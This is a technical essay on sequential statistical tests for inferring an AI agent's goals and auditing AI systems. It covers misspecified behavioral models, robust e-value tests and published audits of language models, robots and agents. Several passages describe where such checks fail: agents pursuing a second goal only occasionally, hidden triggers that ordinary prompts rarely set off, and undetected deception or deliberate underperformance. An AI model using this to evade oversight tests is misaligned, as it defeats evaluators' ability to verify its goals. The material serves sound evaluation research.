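A test that limits false rejections to 5% does so for coin-seekers that behave as the model predicts. A real agent might want the coin and still reach it less often than the model predicts, because it plans badly, overlooks some coins or has habits the model leaves out. Statisticians call this mismatch *misspecification*. Ville's inequality still holds, but its limit on the error rate doesn't cover the real agent.

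### Drift toward the closest prediction

When no listed goal matches the agent's real behavior, the log likelihood ratio of the coin goal to a rival still moves steadily in one direction. Its average change per trial is

KL(real behavior, rival's prediction) − KL(real behavior, coin goal's prediction)

so the evidence builds up for whichever prediction is closer to what the agent does. *An inferential measure of dependence between two systems using Bayesian model comparison* (2024) derives the same result for statistical models in general. If both models are wrong and one is closer, the log ratio grows roughly in proportion to the sample size and tends to plus or minus infinity.

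Suppose a clumsy coin-seeker reaches the coin in 60% of trials. The KL divergence from its behavior to the coin goal's prediction of 80% is 0.105, and to the nearest-object goal's prediction of 50% it is 0.020, so the evidence shifts toward the nearest-object goal by an average of 0.085 per trial. An SPRT between these two goals with thresholds of 19 and 1/19 picks the wrong one about three times in four. With stricter thresholds of 1,000 and 1/1,000, it is wrong more than 90% of the time. *Mismatched Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas, 2021) proves that whenever the evidence favors the wrong hypothesis on average, the probability of error tends to 1 as the thresholds get stricter.

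The rival goal determines how wrong the model can be before this happens. The drift changes sign when a coin-seeker's rate falls below about 66% if the rival is the nearest-object goal, but not until 50% if the rival is the exit goal. A test of coin against exit therefore usually identifies the same clumsy agent's goal correctly.

The verdict gives almost no warning that the model is wrong. *Fading Boundaries* (Fauß and Poor, 2020) points out that an SPRT always ends with the likelihood ratio close to a threshold, so a verdict from a badly fitting model looks as convincing as any other. Only the length of the test offers a hint. When the lead-of-three test compares coin with exit, 24% of tests on a nearest-object agent last more than eleven trials, compared with 2.5% of tests on a coin-seeker that fits the model. The other 76% of tests on the nearest-object agent end within eleven trials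 and look normal.

### What happens to alpha

The one-sided test rejects the coin goal when the bettor's wealth reaches 20, which takes a lead of three exit moves. Let p be the coin-seeker's true coin rate, and let r be the chance that the exit ever gets one move ahead. Either the first move goes to the exit, or it goes to the coin and the exit then has to make up two moves. So r = (1 − p) + p × r², whose relevant solution for p of at least one half is r = (1 − p)/p. A lead of three takes three such gains, and the false rejection rate is ((1 − p)/p)³:

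| True coin rate of a coin-seeker | Average multiplier per trial | Chance of a false rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 1.38 | 7.9% |
| 0.6 | 1.75 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 2.13 | 100% |

The test is somewhat conservative because exit moves come in whole numbers, so its error rate stays under 5% until the coin rate drops to about 73%. Below that, the error rate exceeds the nominal alpha, and more data doesn't help because further trials only add chances to reach the threshold.

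A stricter threshold lowers the error rate, but it also makes the real rate a larger multiple of the guaranteed one. With a lead of ten, the guaranteed rate is about one in a million. For a coin-seeker at 70%, the real rate is about one in 4,800, more than 200 times as high. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas note that suitable thresholds can fully restore the SPRT's efficiency under a wrong model, but choosing them requires knowing the true probabilities. At a coin rate of 60%, for example, keeping false rejections under 5% requires a lead of eight.

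A bettor who learns the exit share from past trials makes matters worse. This bettor eventually rejects the coin goal for every coin-seeker whose rate isn't exactly 80%, whereas the exit bettor loses money against most coin-seekers at 70%. At a rate of 79%, rejection takes roughly 26,000 trials. An evaluator who can run many trials with a powerful test should therefore expect to reject almost any precisely stated goal, including the one the agent holds.

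### Small errors in the model

Researchers who study human preferences have long worried that small modeling errors might do serious harm. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) considered a program that infers the reward a person is pursuing from the person's actions. They measured the error in the behavioral model by the KL divergence between the person's real action probabilities and the assumed ones, and the error in the inference by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

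Their first theorem covers problems with continuous actions, such as choosing how much power to give an engine. For any observations and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behavior is as close to the model as one likes in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half its largest possible value. In their example, the program observes a single action, a number between 0 and 1. The imagined person gives a tiny window around that number a billion times the weight it has in the model, but only if their reward parameter is below 0.001. The window is too narrow to affect the KL much, but the observed action is strong evidence for a parameter below 0.001, and a program whose model lacks the window can infer a completely different value.

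Hong and colleagues regard such a person as contrived, since the deviations sit exactly on the actions that happen to be in the data. Their second theorem excludes these cases by requiring that the log probability of every action, seen as a function of the reward parameters, curve downward everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, once an action has become less likely as a reward rises, it can't become more likely again as the reward rises further. Under this condition,

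expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average KL between real and assumed behavior

with the average taken over the situations the person actually gets into. The harm is then at most linear in the modeling error. The condition sounds mild, but the paper also gives a simple navigation problem that violates it.

The experiments supported the optimistic theorem. In three small grid worlds, simulated demonstrators underestimated a 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction, or cared too little about later rewards. In the game Lunar Lander, the program had to infer the landing pad's location from demonstrators who misjudged their engines or hadn't finished learning to fly. The researchers also recorded ten human players, who tended to crash before moving far enough sideways, and shifted the assumed model step by step from near-perfect play toward a policy that imitated them. The inferred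 reward improved as the model did, and small modeling errors never led to large reward errors.

Later work is mixed on how much a wrong behavioral model matters. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) looked for the exact conditions under which each standard model can be wrong without invalidating the inference. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), it found that a wrong model almost always produces a wrong reward function, and that the Boltzmann rule leads to the right optimal behavior in the long run only if the real agent takes its best actions most often. The coin-against-exit test has the same weak requirement, since it drifts in the right direction whenever a coin-seeker goes to the coin more than half the time. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an error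 in the rationality parameter only rescales the inferred reward.

A wrong scale can be tolerable when estimating a reward, but it causes false rejections in a test that assumes a fixed coin rate of 80%. If a coin-seeker's actual rate is 70%, its KL divergence from the prediction is only 0.028, yet the test wrongly rejects its goal five times as often as it should.

### Widening the null

The most direct remedy is to let the null include every behavior within a stated distance of the prediction. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) measures this distance by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. With a tolerance of 0.1, a coin-seeker predicted to go to the coin 80% of the time may go there anywhere from 70% to 90% of the time. In the corridor, this works like the earlier competence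 floor at a coin rate of 70%, but in richer mazes the tolerance also covers departures from the prediction that no value of b would produce.

If the agent seeks the exit, the log wealth grows by 0.534 per trial instead of 0.832, and the test takes about 7 trials instead of 5. In return, the false rejection rate for a coin-seeker at 70% falls from 7.9% to 2.6%. Agents at 60% are outside the tolerance, and the test still rejects the coin goal for more than 5% of them.

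Saha and Ramdas also limit what it costs a bettor to learn the agent's behavior from past trials instead of betting on a particular rival. If there are d possible outcomes per trial, then after n trials the bettor's expected log wealth is at most

ln of the binomial coefficient (n + d − 1 choose d − 1)

below that of someone who knew the agent's behavior from the start. In the corridor d is 2, and the limit is ln(n + 1), or 3.0 after 20 trials. With ten possible routes it would be 16.1. This learning cost grows only with the logarithm of n, so in a long enough test the growth rate approaches the smallest KL between the agent's behavior and anything the null allows, which is the best any valid test can do.

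As with the competence floor, the evaluator has to choose the tolerance before the test, and no theorem determines its value. The test may need a tolerance of 0.4 for an agent that tends to repeat its last move, because the agent's rate of coin moves can fall from 80% to 40% after an exit move. With a tolerance that wide, the coin-goal hypothesis would also include an agent that heads for the nearest object.

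### Capping the evidence from a single trial

Modeling errors do the most damage when one trial can decide the test. Suppose the coin is right beside the agent and, under the behavioral model, a coin-seeker goes to the exit in 0.1% of trials and an exit-seeker in 80%. A single move to the exit then multiplies the wealth by 800. If a real coin-seeker overlooks the coin and walks to the exit in 5% of trials, the chance of a false rejection within the first three trials is 14%.

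In 1965 Peter Huber proposed capping the likelihood ratio of each observation. The caps are set by comparing the two hypotheses at their most similar. If any 5% of trials may go wrong in any way, a coin-seeker may go to the exit up to 5.1% of the time, and an exit-seeker may do so as little as 76% of the time. An exit move then multiplies the wealth by 0.76/0.051, or 14.9, instead of 800, and a coin move multiplies it by 0.25 instead of 0.20. One exit move is no longer enough to reject the coin goal, but two in quick succession are. For an exit-seeker that follows the model exactly, the growth per trial drops from 5.0 to 1.9, which is still fast.

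Huber proved that a test with these caps minimizes the worst-case error rates but didn't explain how to set its thresholds for a chosen alpha. Saha and Ramdas (2024) solve this problem in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* by dividing each capped ratio by an upper bound on its average under the widened null. The result is an e-value. Its error limit holds even if the agent's lapses depend on earlier events, as long as the agent's probabilities given the past stay within the tolerance on every trial. As the tolerance shrinks, the growth rate approaches that of the ordinary test.

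This method widens both hypotheses, so the tolerance must be less than half the total variation distance between them. In the corridor, the coin and exit hypotheses are 0.6 apart, so the tolerance must be under 0.3. The coin and nearest-object hypotheses are only 0.3 apart, so it must be under 0.15.

### Betting on an average

An evaluator can also test a weaker claim that needs less of the model to be right. Suppose each trial in a larger maze gets a score X between 0 and 1 for the share of the agent's steps that lead toward the exit. A full behavioral model would have to give the probability of every possible path. A *bounded-mean* test needs only the claim that a coin-seeker's average score is at most some number m, such as 0.2. The bettor multiplies the wealth by

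1 + λ × (X − m)

on each trial, with λ chosen in advance between 0 and 1/m. If the average score is at most m, this factor averages at most 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. *Beyond First-order Asymptotics in Sequential Mean Testing* (2026) studies tests of this kind, in which the null fixes the mean and leaves everything else about the distribution open.

With m = 0.2 and λ = 3.75, a score of 1 multiplies the wealth by 4 and a score of 0 multiplies it by 1/4, so the exit bet in the corridor was already a bounded-mean bet. The method has no advantage in the corridor because, with only two outcomes, the mean determines the whole distribution. It helps when outcomes are graded and their exact probabilities are hard to predict.

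The drawback is that the bettor can't exploit surprising details. If coin-seekers almost always score between 0.1 and 0.3 under the full model, a single score of 0.9 is strong evidence against the coin goal, but the bounded-mean bettor only multiplies the wealth by 3.6. The conclusion is also narrower, because rejection shows only that the agent's average score is above 0.2. This counts against the coin goal only if coin-seekers really average 0.2 or less. If clumsy coin-seekers average 0.3, the test fails just as the original one did.

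### Learning each goal's behavior from examples

The remedies so far guard against an error of unknown form. An evaluator who has examples of agents pursuing each goal can instead replace the behavioral model with a learned one. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) trains a separate policy for each candidate goal by imitating agents that pursue it, then checks which policy best matches the first part of a new path.

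Learning policies by imitation can recover information that is lost when a recognizer assumes good planning. In one experiment, two goals lay in different corners of a grid, with several equally short routes to each. The demonstrators always went north first to reach one goal and east first to reach the other. The imitation policies identified the goal perfectly from the first 20% to 40% of the path. A recognizer that used reinforcement learning to learn how to reach each goal did about as well as guessing, because it treated the routes as equally good.

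The advantage of imitation depends on the agent actually behaving oddly. The researchers scored each method by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect recognition. With six candidate goals and 30% of the path visible, the simplest imitation method scored 0.84 and the reinforcement learning method 0.57 when the agents made pointless turns. When the agents took the shortest path, the scores were 0.79 and 0.87, and the simplest imitation method scored lower in all nine combinations of goal count and visibility. Alanqary and colleagues saw a similar trade-off. Their model of agents that plan only a few steps ahead matched human judgments best overall but did slightly worse than simpler models on paths where the only mistakes were slips in single actions.

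GRAIL's scores can't be used directly in a sequential test. They are average squared differences between predicted and observed actions, not probabilities, so Ville's inequality doesn't apply to them. Elhadad and colleagues list calibrated probabilistic scores as future work. An evaluator who trains policies that do output probabilities can safely use a learned policy for the exit goal to bet against the coin goal, since a poor bet only slows the test. But the learned policy for the coin goal sets the odds, so any error in it can raise the false rejection rate. The evaluator would need to put a tolerance around it large enough to cover the learning error.

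Learned policies may be most useful for agents that standard behavioral models are unlikely to fit well, such as those built on language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes the usual assumptions about noisy reward maximization as unlikely to hold for these agents.

### Calibrating on agents with known goals

The evaluator can use the same idea to check the whole test. The evaluator trains a batch of agents on mazes where the coin moves around and only the coin earns reward, confirms that they go after coins, and runs the planned test on each. Every rejection of the coin goal is then a false rejection, and the evaluator can count these without trusting any behavioral model.

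If the test rejects the coin goal for none of 59 such agents, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its false rejection rate for agents of this kind is below 5%, because a test with a 5% rate would make no false rejections only 4.8% of the time. However, a test with a true rate of 1.6% would fail this check about 60% of the time. With 181 agents, the evaluator can allow four false rejections and reach the same conclusion, and the test with the 1.6% rate then passes 84% of the time.

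Testing whole agents is safer than measuring their average coin rate and using that in the null. Suppose half of all coin-seekers go to the coin 90% of the time and the other half 70%. The average is 80%, as the model assumes. But the false rejection rates are 0.1% for the first group and 7.9% for the second. They average 4.0%, not the 1.6% expected under the model, and nearly all the false rejections are in the 70% group.

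Schwarzer and colleagues take this approach furthest. They train a network on behavior paired with known rewards to infer rewards directly from behavior, without an explicit behavioral model. They prove that with enough data the network's inferences become as accurate as the behavior allows. The proof requires new behavior to come from the same source as the training examples, but nobody has to know what that source is like.

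That requirement is hard to meet when the question is whether training went wrong. The calibration agents learned to find coins anywhere, so their behavior would not show whether the agent under test recognizes coins less reliably away from exits. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) infers simulated agents' goals and beliefs from their paths. It explains that these inferences can be checked because the simulation records the agents' true mental states, not because behavior alone would identify them. Evaluators can reduce this problem by varying the calibration training as widely as is practical, including runs that closely resemble the training of the agent under test.

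### When the test rejects every goal on the list

Suppose an agent goes to the coin 65% of the time, and a bettor who learns from past trials bets against each of the three goals. The bettor typically rejects the exit goal after about 8 trials, the coin goal after about 83 and the nearest-object goal after about 114. No goal is left, so either the list or the behavioral model is probably at fault, but the rejections don't determine which. At least three explanations predict a coin rate of 65%:

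- The agent seeks the coin with a b of 0.62 instead of 1.386.
- It seeks the coin on half of all trials and heads for the nearest object on the rest, which gives an average of 0.8 and 0.5.
- It pursues something else that happens to lie toward the coin somewhat more often than not.

Trials with the coin and the exit together at one end can help separate these explanations, which more trials of the same kind can't do. The clumsy coin-seeker reaches the shared end 65% of the time, while the agent that switches between two goals reaches it 80% of the time because both goals lead there.

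Methods that only compare the listed goals with each other can't detect that none of them fits. The matrix SPRT would accept either the coin goal or the nearest-object goal for this agent, and GRAIL always returns the goal with the best score. Elhadad and colleagues acknowledge that recognizing a goal outside the list would require additional tools, such as a way to detect novel behavior. A bettor whose alternatives aren't limited to the listed goals is one such tool.

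Widening the nulls makes the alarm much less sensitive. With a tolerance of 0.1, the coin goal covers rates from 70% to 90% and the nearest-object goal covers 40% to 60%. The agent at 65% falls between these ranges, but so close to both that rejecting the whole list takes about 1,200 trials instead of 114. With a tolerance of 0.15, the gap closes, and the evaluator would never learn from the corridor that neither goal describes the agent well.

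## Sequential tests run on AI systems

A wrong behavioral model can invalidate the error guarantee of any test of an agent's goal. Researchers running sequential tests on real AI systems have mostly avoided this problem by testing something they can score directly, such as whether a language model has changed since its last inspection or whether a new robot controller outperforms the old one.

### Comparing a system with an earlier version

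Developers often go on training a language model after it has passed a safety evaluation, and the extra training can change behavior that nobody meant to change. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a test for such changes. The evaluator sends the same prompts to the old and new versions, and a program scores every reply from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. The null hypothesis is that the old and new distributions of scores differ by no more than a tolerance ε. Each prompt multiplies the bettor's wealth by

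(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / exp(ε)

Here φ is a small neural network, trained only on earlier batches of prompts, that turns a score into a bet between −1/2 and 1/2. The researchers define the distance between the two versions as the largest average value of φ(old score) − φ(new score) that any such network could achieve. Under the null, the numerator therefore averages at most 1 + ε, which never exceeds exp(ε). This makes the factor an e-value, so the evaluator can reject the null once the wealth reaches 1/alpha.

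This test doesn't require predicting what either version will do, but it takes longer. Suppose an evaluator uses the corridor to compare an old checkpoint, which goes to the exit 20% of the time, with a new one that heads for the nearest object after further training. With no tolerance, the best bet raises the log wealth by 0.096 per pair of trials, so rejection takes about 31 pairs. A bettor who knew the 20% rate in advance needed about 13 trials.

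The tolerance also makes differences harder to detect. With ε = 0.1, the test deducts 0.1 per pair from the bettor, who gains only 0.096, so it will probably never reject, although the exit rates differ by 30 percentage points. Richter and colleagues prove that their test eventually detects a change larger than the tolerance, but only if the network's bets keep gaining more than this deduction.

The main experiment used ten checkpoints from each of three open models (Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral), saved while further training on 50,000 unsafe replies removed the models' safety training. Each checkpoint's toxicity was tested against the original's 48 times, with up to 2,000 prompts per test, no tolerance and an alpha of 0.05. For Llama 3, the test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for checkpoints that had moved further away.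 When both sets of replies came from the same original model, the false rejection rate stayed below 5%.

The results with a tolerance are harder to judge. Richter and colleagues trained Llama 3 on five groups of tasks unrelated to safety, and its toxicity rose. One of the resulting models was more toxic than a version someone had deliberately trained to refuse less. For another, the test rejected the null in 3 of 24 runs at two tolerances that the researchers estimated the model had not exceeded. A test with a 5% error rate would produce at least three false rejections in 24 runs about 12% of the time, so this may be chance. But in a separate check, the estimated distances for some checkpoints kept growing until the network had seen the entire prompt set. If the estimates are too low, some of these rejections may be correct.

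Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, use a similar multiplier to compare robot controllers. Their null is that the new controller's average score is no higher than the old one's, and each pair of trials multiplies the wealth by

1 + ξ × (new score − old score)

with ξ between 0 and 1, chosen from earlier trials. The scores can be graded, so a robot that completes five of six subtasks gets more credit than one that never moves.

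The new test was applied to existing recordings of five tasks on real robots and five in simulation. The real-robot data set had 500 trials. The best sequential test that used only success or failure needed 376 of them, and the new test with graded scores needed 286. The simulation data set had 2,000 trials, of which the same two tests needed 1,280 and 598. On the apple-cutting task, the success-or-failure data did not allow a decision after 50 trials per controller, while graded scores allowed one after 29.

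The 70% saving in simulation is relative to the batch the original researchers collected, not the smallest adequate batch. On the real robots, an older betting method needed 260 trials, slightly fewer than the new one. However, each recording is a single sequence, so small differences between methods could be due to chance. The advantage of graded scores is much larger, which suggests that an evaluator of a maze agent should record more than which object the agent reached.

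### Searching for weak spots

An AI system can do well on average and still fail badly on one kind of input. Auditors usually look for such failures by trying a few cases and following up whatever looks suspicious, which is the kind of adaptive choice that ordinary tests don't allow. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, turn this search into a bet with two opposing null hypotheses:

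- *The model's null*: every subgroup that makes up at least a given share of inputs, such as 5%, reaches a target accuracy q.
- *The auditor's null*: within a budget of m observations, the auditor's search will settle on subgroups that fall short of q and stay there.

Rejecting the model's null shows that a weak spot exists, while rejecting the auditor's null means the system has passed this particular audit. The two nulls can't both be true, so the auditor can test each at the full alpha.

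Zhou and colleagues compare four e-processes for testing the model's null hypothesis. The simplest is the likelihood ratio of a fixed accuracy below q to q itself. The second replaces the fixed accuracy with one predicted from earlier results. The other two add *change-point detection* to these by dividing the starting money among many accounts that begin betting at different times.

The separate accounts help because an auditor usually loses money before finding anything. Suppose q is 83%, the bettor expects an accuracy of 58%, and the first 20 answers are all correct. The simple ratio falls to about 0.0008 and must then grow 26,000-fold to reach 20. An account that starts at the 21st observation with 2% of the money needs to grow only 1,000-fold.

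In one experiment, the researchers used GPQA, a set of hard science questions, to simulate a system that did worse on chemistry. Over 100 repetitions, the e-process with both predictions and change-point detection found the weakness most often. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could reject the model's null after 15 to 25 observations. Zhou and colleagues' headline figure of about 20 cases therefore describes a favorable situation, and an auditor who doesn't know where the weakness is should not expect to find it that quickly.

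They also audited a program that extracts patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The program agreed with human annotators in 88% of 2,268 comparisons, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories. With a target agreement rate of 83%, the same e-process again did best among those that had to search for weak categories. The auditor learned to sample these more often without knowing the categories. A bettor who sampled only the category with 58% agreement would gain 0.172 in log wealth per observation and reject after about 17 observations. If agreement in the worst category were 75%, the bettor would need about 147 observations.

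A system takes longer to pass than to fail. Zhou and colleagues prove that no anytime-valid test can reject the auditor's null with probability above alpha before the budget is spent. Suppose the budget is 50 observations and the first 30 answers are correct. A search that finds a weak spot at the 50th observation could have produced the same 30 answers, so they are no evidence against the auditor's null. The test therefore starts betting only at the 50th observation. With a target of 83%, a correct answer multiplies the wealth by at most 1/0.83, or about 1.2, so a pass takes at least 17 more scored answers.

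The meaning of a pass also depends on how well the auditor searched. In the GPQA experiment, auditors who sampled evenly or followed a fixed plan often passed systems that had a weak spot. These passes were correct, since the search had found no weak spot, but a reader could easily mistake them for evidence that the system was reliable. Zhou and colleagues prove that, as the budget grows, a pass comes to mean that the system has no weak spot, provided the search is certain to find one eventually if it exists.

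Adaptive choice is less useful when the aim is to measure an average. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, estimate a new model's accuracy on a fixed list of questions. They bet against every possible accuracy and keep those not yet rejected, which gives a range that is valid at every moment, unlike the Bayesian intervals in AISI's optstop. They use earlier models' records to choose informative questions, but on some data sets, choosing uniformly at random worked better. This is partly because bets must be small when the selection rule rarely picks some questions.

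### An e-process and an SPRT on the same data

Many companies resell access to language models, and a customer who pays for one model may get replies from a cheaper one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) detects this by asking the service for random digits. Language models are bad at producing random digits, and their biases differ from model to model. The null hypothesis is that the advertised model produced all the replies.

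Their main method, IRIS, fixes the number of queries before contacting the suspect service. It first runs a small pilot on models whose identity is known, measures how fast the error falls with each query, and calculates how many queries the audit will need. In effect, the pilot estimates how fast evidence will accumulate, a rate that was given in the corridor example.

They also tried two sequential tests, an e-process and an SPRT, on the same 2,000 simulated streams of up to 200 queries, with an alpha of 0.05. The advertised model was a medium-sized Qwen 3 model, and the dishonest service sent 30% of the queries elsewhere. When all the replies came from the advertised model, the e-process falsely rejected the null in 0.45% of streams and the SPRT in 2.35%. Both rates are below the 5% limit, but the e-process was much more conservative.

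The e-process caught over 99% of the dishonest services. It took about 28 queries on average when the substitute was a model of another size from the same family and about 68 when it was an unrelated model. Zhang and colleagues describe these averages as comparable to the fixed budget, with a modest number of extra queries in the easiest cases. When the substitute answered every query, the averages fell to about 8 and 17. When the only difference was the advertised model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its replies are, the e-process rejected in 0.95% of streams.

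Partial substitution has a counterpart in tests of goals, because an agent might pursue a different goal only some of the time. If the corridor agent seeks the exit on 30% of trials and the coin on the rest, it goes to the exit 38% of the time, and even the best bet needs about 35 trials to reject the coin goal. If it seeks the exit on 10% of trials, rejection takes about 285 trials. The number of queries IRIS needs grows more slowly as substitution becomes rarer. For typical pairs of commercial models, it doubled each time the share of substituted replies halved, from about 8 queries at a share of 40% to 64 at 5%.

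The difference is that IRIS can look for replies that the advertised model almost never gives, whereas a coin-seeker goes to the exit on a fifth of trials. An evaluator who suspects an occasional second goal should therefore look for trials in which the main goal almost never leads to the suspicious move. If a coin-seeker went to the exit only 1% of the time, the test would need about 25 trials instead of 285 to detect an agent that sought the exit on 10% of trials. The 1% figure would have to be right, however, because a coin-seeker that sometimes overlooks the coin would look the same as an agent with a second goal.

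### Stopping an agent partway through a task

The observations can also be the steps of a single run. Language-model agents often take many steps to answer a question, and developers spot runs that are going wrong by using *verifiers*, separate models that score each step. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) turns these scores into a sequential test. The null hypothesis is that the run will end in a correct answer, and the test statistic is the probability of the scores so far in failed runs divided by their probability in successful ones.

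Nobody knows these probabilities, so the researchers estimate the ratio from a few hundred runs whose outcome is known. An estimated ratio isn't exactly an e-process, so Ville's inequality no longer guarantees the error rate at a threshold of 1/alpha. They instead record the highest ratio each successful run reached and set the threshold so that few successful runs exceed it. For 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is at most 5%, this takes at least 59 successful runs, the same number as in the check on agents with known goals.

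They tested the method on six sets of questions with three agents. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the results with a permitted false alarm rate of 40% were:

| Method | Successful runs stopped by mistake | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier scores | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
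| Verifier scores, threshold set from data | 12% | 36% |

Ville's threshold gave a false-alarm rate slightly above its limit here and also failed on a set of mathematics problems. These failures show how errors in the assumed probabilities break the guarantee. Setting the threshold from data fixed this, and using the ratio caught more than twice as many failing runs as using the raw scores.

A limit of 40% is far too loose for rejecting a claim about an agent's goal. It can make sense for saving computation, where a mistake loses only one answer. On the mathematics problems, stopping runs early cut computation by 16% and lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%. The guarantee also covers only runs that resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

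### How researchers test goals now

Studies of what trained agents pursue mostly use fixed batches of episodes. Brown and Young studied how training shapes an agent's goals by giving maze agents a choice between two objects that differed in color and shape. They tested 298 agents on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, or 27,600 episodes per agent. For each pair, they recorded how often the agent reached each object first, or neither within 200 steps. Agents usually followed the shape of the object they had trained on more than its color. Agents trained on two goals in succession still valued features of the earlier one, so an evaluator's list of candidate goals should include those from earlier stages of training.

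Abdel Sadek and colleagues evaluated their agents on 256 levels in which the intended and unintended goals usually call for different behavior. Agents trained on a fixed mixture of levels went to the corner instead of the cheese unless at least about 10% of the training levels distinguished the two goals. Training methods that look for levels where the agent does badly prevented this when the share of such distinguishing levels was 1%.

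Both studies measured behavior and compared training methods, and neither was designed to reject a goal hypothesis. A fixed batch of episodes suits measurement and comparison because it estimates every agent's behavior with equal precision. Simulated episodes also cost little and can run in parallel. A sequential test becomes attractive when episodes are slow or expensive, or when the evaluator only needs to accept or reject a hypothesis.

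### The maze study as a sequential test: an illustration

The hypothetical design below shows how such a test could work in Brown and Young's setting. Its choice rates come from the corridor example, not from their data.

Suppose an agent was trained to reach a red cross, and an evaluator wants to know whether it pursues red things or crosses. Each episode takes place in a new random maze with a red diamond and a black cross. Among episodes in which the agent reaches either object, it reaches the red diamond first 80% of the time if it pursues red things and 20% of the time if it pursues crosses. An SPRT that stops once one object has been reached first three more times than the other needs 4.85 of these episodes on average instead of 100, and it picks the wrong goal 1.5% of the time.

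The test also needs the probability, under each goal, of an episode in which the agent reaches neither object. If these episodes are equally likely under both goals, they leave the likelihood ratio unchanged and only make the test take longer. If an agent that pursues shapes fails to reach either object more often, they are evidence for the shape goal, and leaving them out would discard that evidence.

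A lead of three would give about four wrong verdicts across all 276 pairs, so an evaluator who wanted a verdict on every pair would need a stricter rule. Requiring a lead of seven keeps the chance of any wrong verdict below 2% and takes an average of 11.7 episodes per pair, or about 3,200 in total instead of 27,600. These figures assume that the agent chooses one object in each pair 80% of the time. If it chooses one only 60% of the time, this test takes 31 episodes on average and picks the wrong object 5.5% of the time. If the agent has no preference, the test takes 49 episodes on average and is equally likely to pick either object. The original study also had to measure how strong each preference was, which the shorter test would do poorly.

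An evaluator who has planned a test on a batch of 100 episodes can stop early without abandoning that test. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, compute after each observation how likely the planned test is to end in rejection if the null is true for the rest of the batch, and stop when this probability is high enough. In the corridor, a test that rejects the coin goal at 29 or more exits in 100 trials has a false rejection rate of 2%. Stopping as soon as the predicted probability reaches one half keeps the rate at or below 4%, by Ville's inequality. An exit-seeker would typically reach that point after about 15 trials and a nearest-object agent after about 30. The one-sided SPRT is faster for the exit-seeker, at 5 trials, but it requires the evaluator to name an alternative.

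Some of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' levels have no solution, which raises a different difficulty. Suppose a fifth of the levels are unsolvable. A mouse that reaches the cheese in 80% of solvable levels then reaches it in only 64% of all levels, and a one-sided test based on an 80% success rate would falsely reject the cheese goal 18% of the time. The evaluator can prevent this by removing unsolvable levels before the mouse runs. The researchers already have a program that finds the best possible result in each level.

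### From a change in behavior to a claim about a goal

The audits of language models, agents and robots test rates of success or changes in behavior. No sequential test aimed directly at an agent's goal or hidden objective seems to have appeared in the research literature by late 2026. To use an existing audit for that purpose, an evaluator also has to work out what each candidate goal predicts about the behavior the audit measures.

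Suppose an agent's exit rate rises from 20% to 40% between two checkpoints. The new checkpoint may still seek the coin but less competently, or it may be as competent as before and now seek the exit on a third of trials. More trials of the same kind can't separate these explanations, as with the agent that went to the coin 65% of the time. Trials with the coin and the exit together at one end can, and an SPRT with 5% error rates needs roughly 25 to 30 of them.

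A finding of no change also needs careful interpretation. Richter and colleagues' test compares a later version of a system with an earlier one, so if the earlier version already pursued the wrong goal, a later version that pursues it in the same way will pass. They also warn that the test isn't designed to find isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that ordinary prompts rarely set off, and that it needs a program to score the behavior being tested. They consider building such a program for deception or for deliberately poor performance on tests an open problem.
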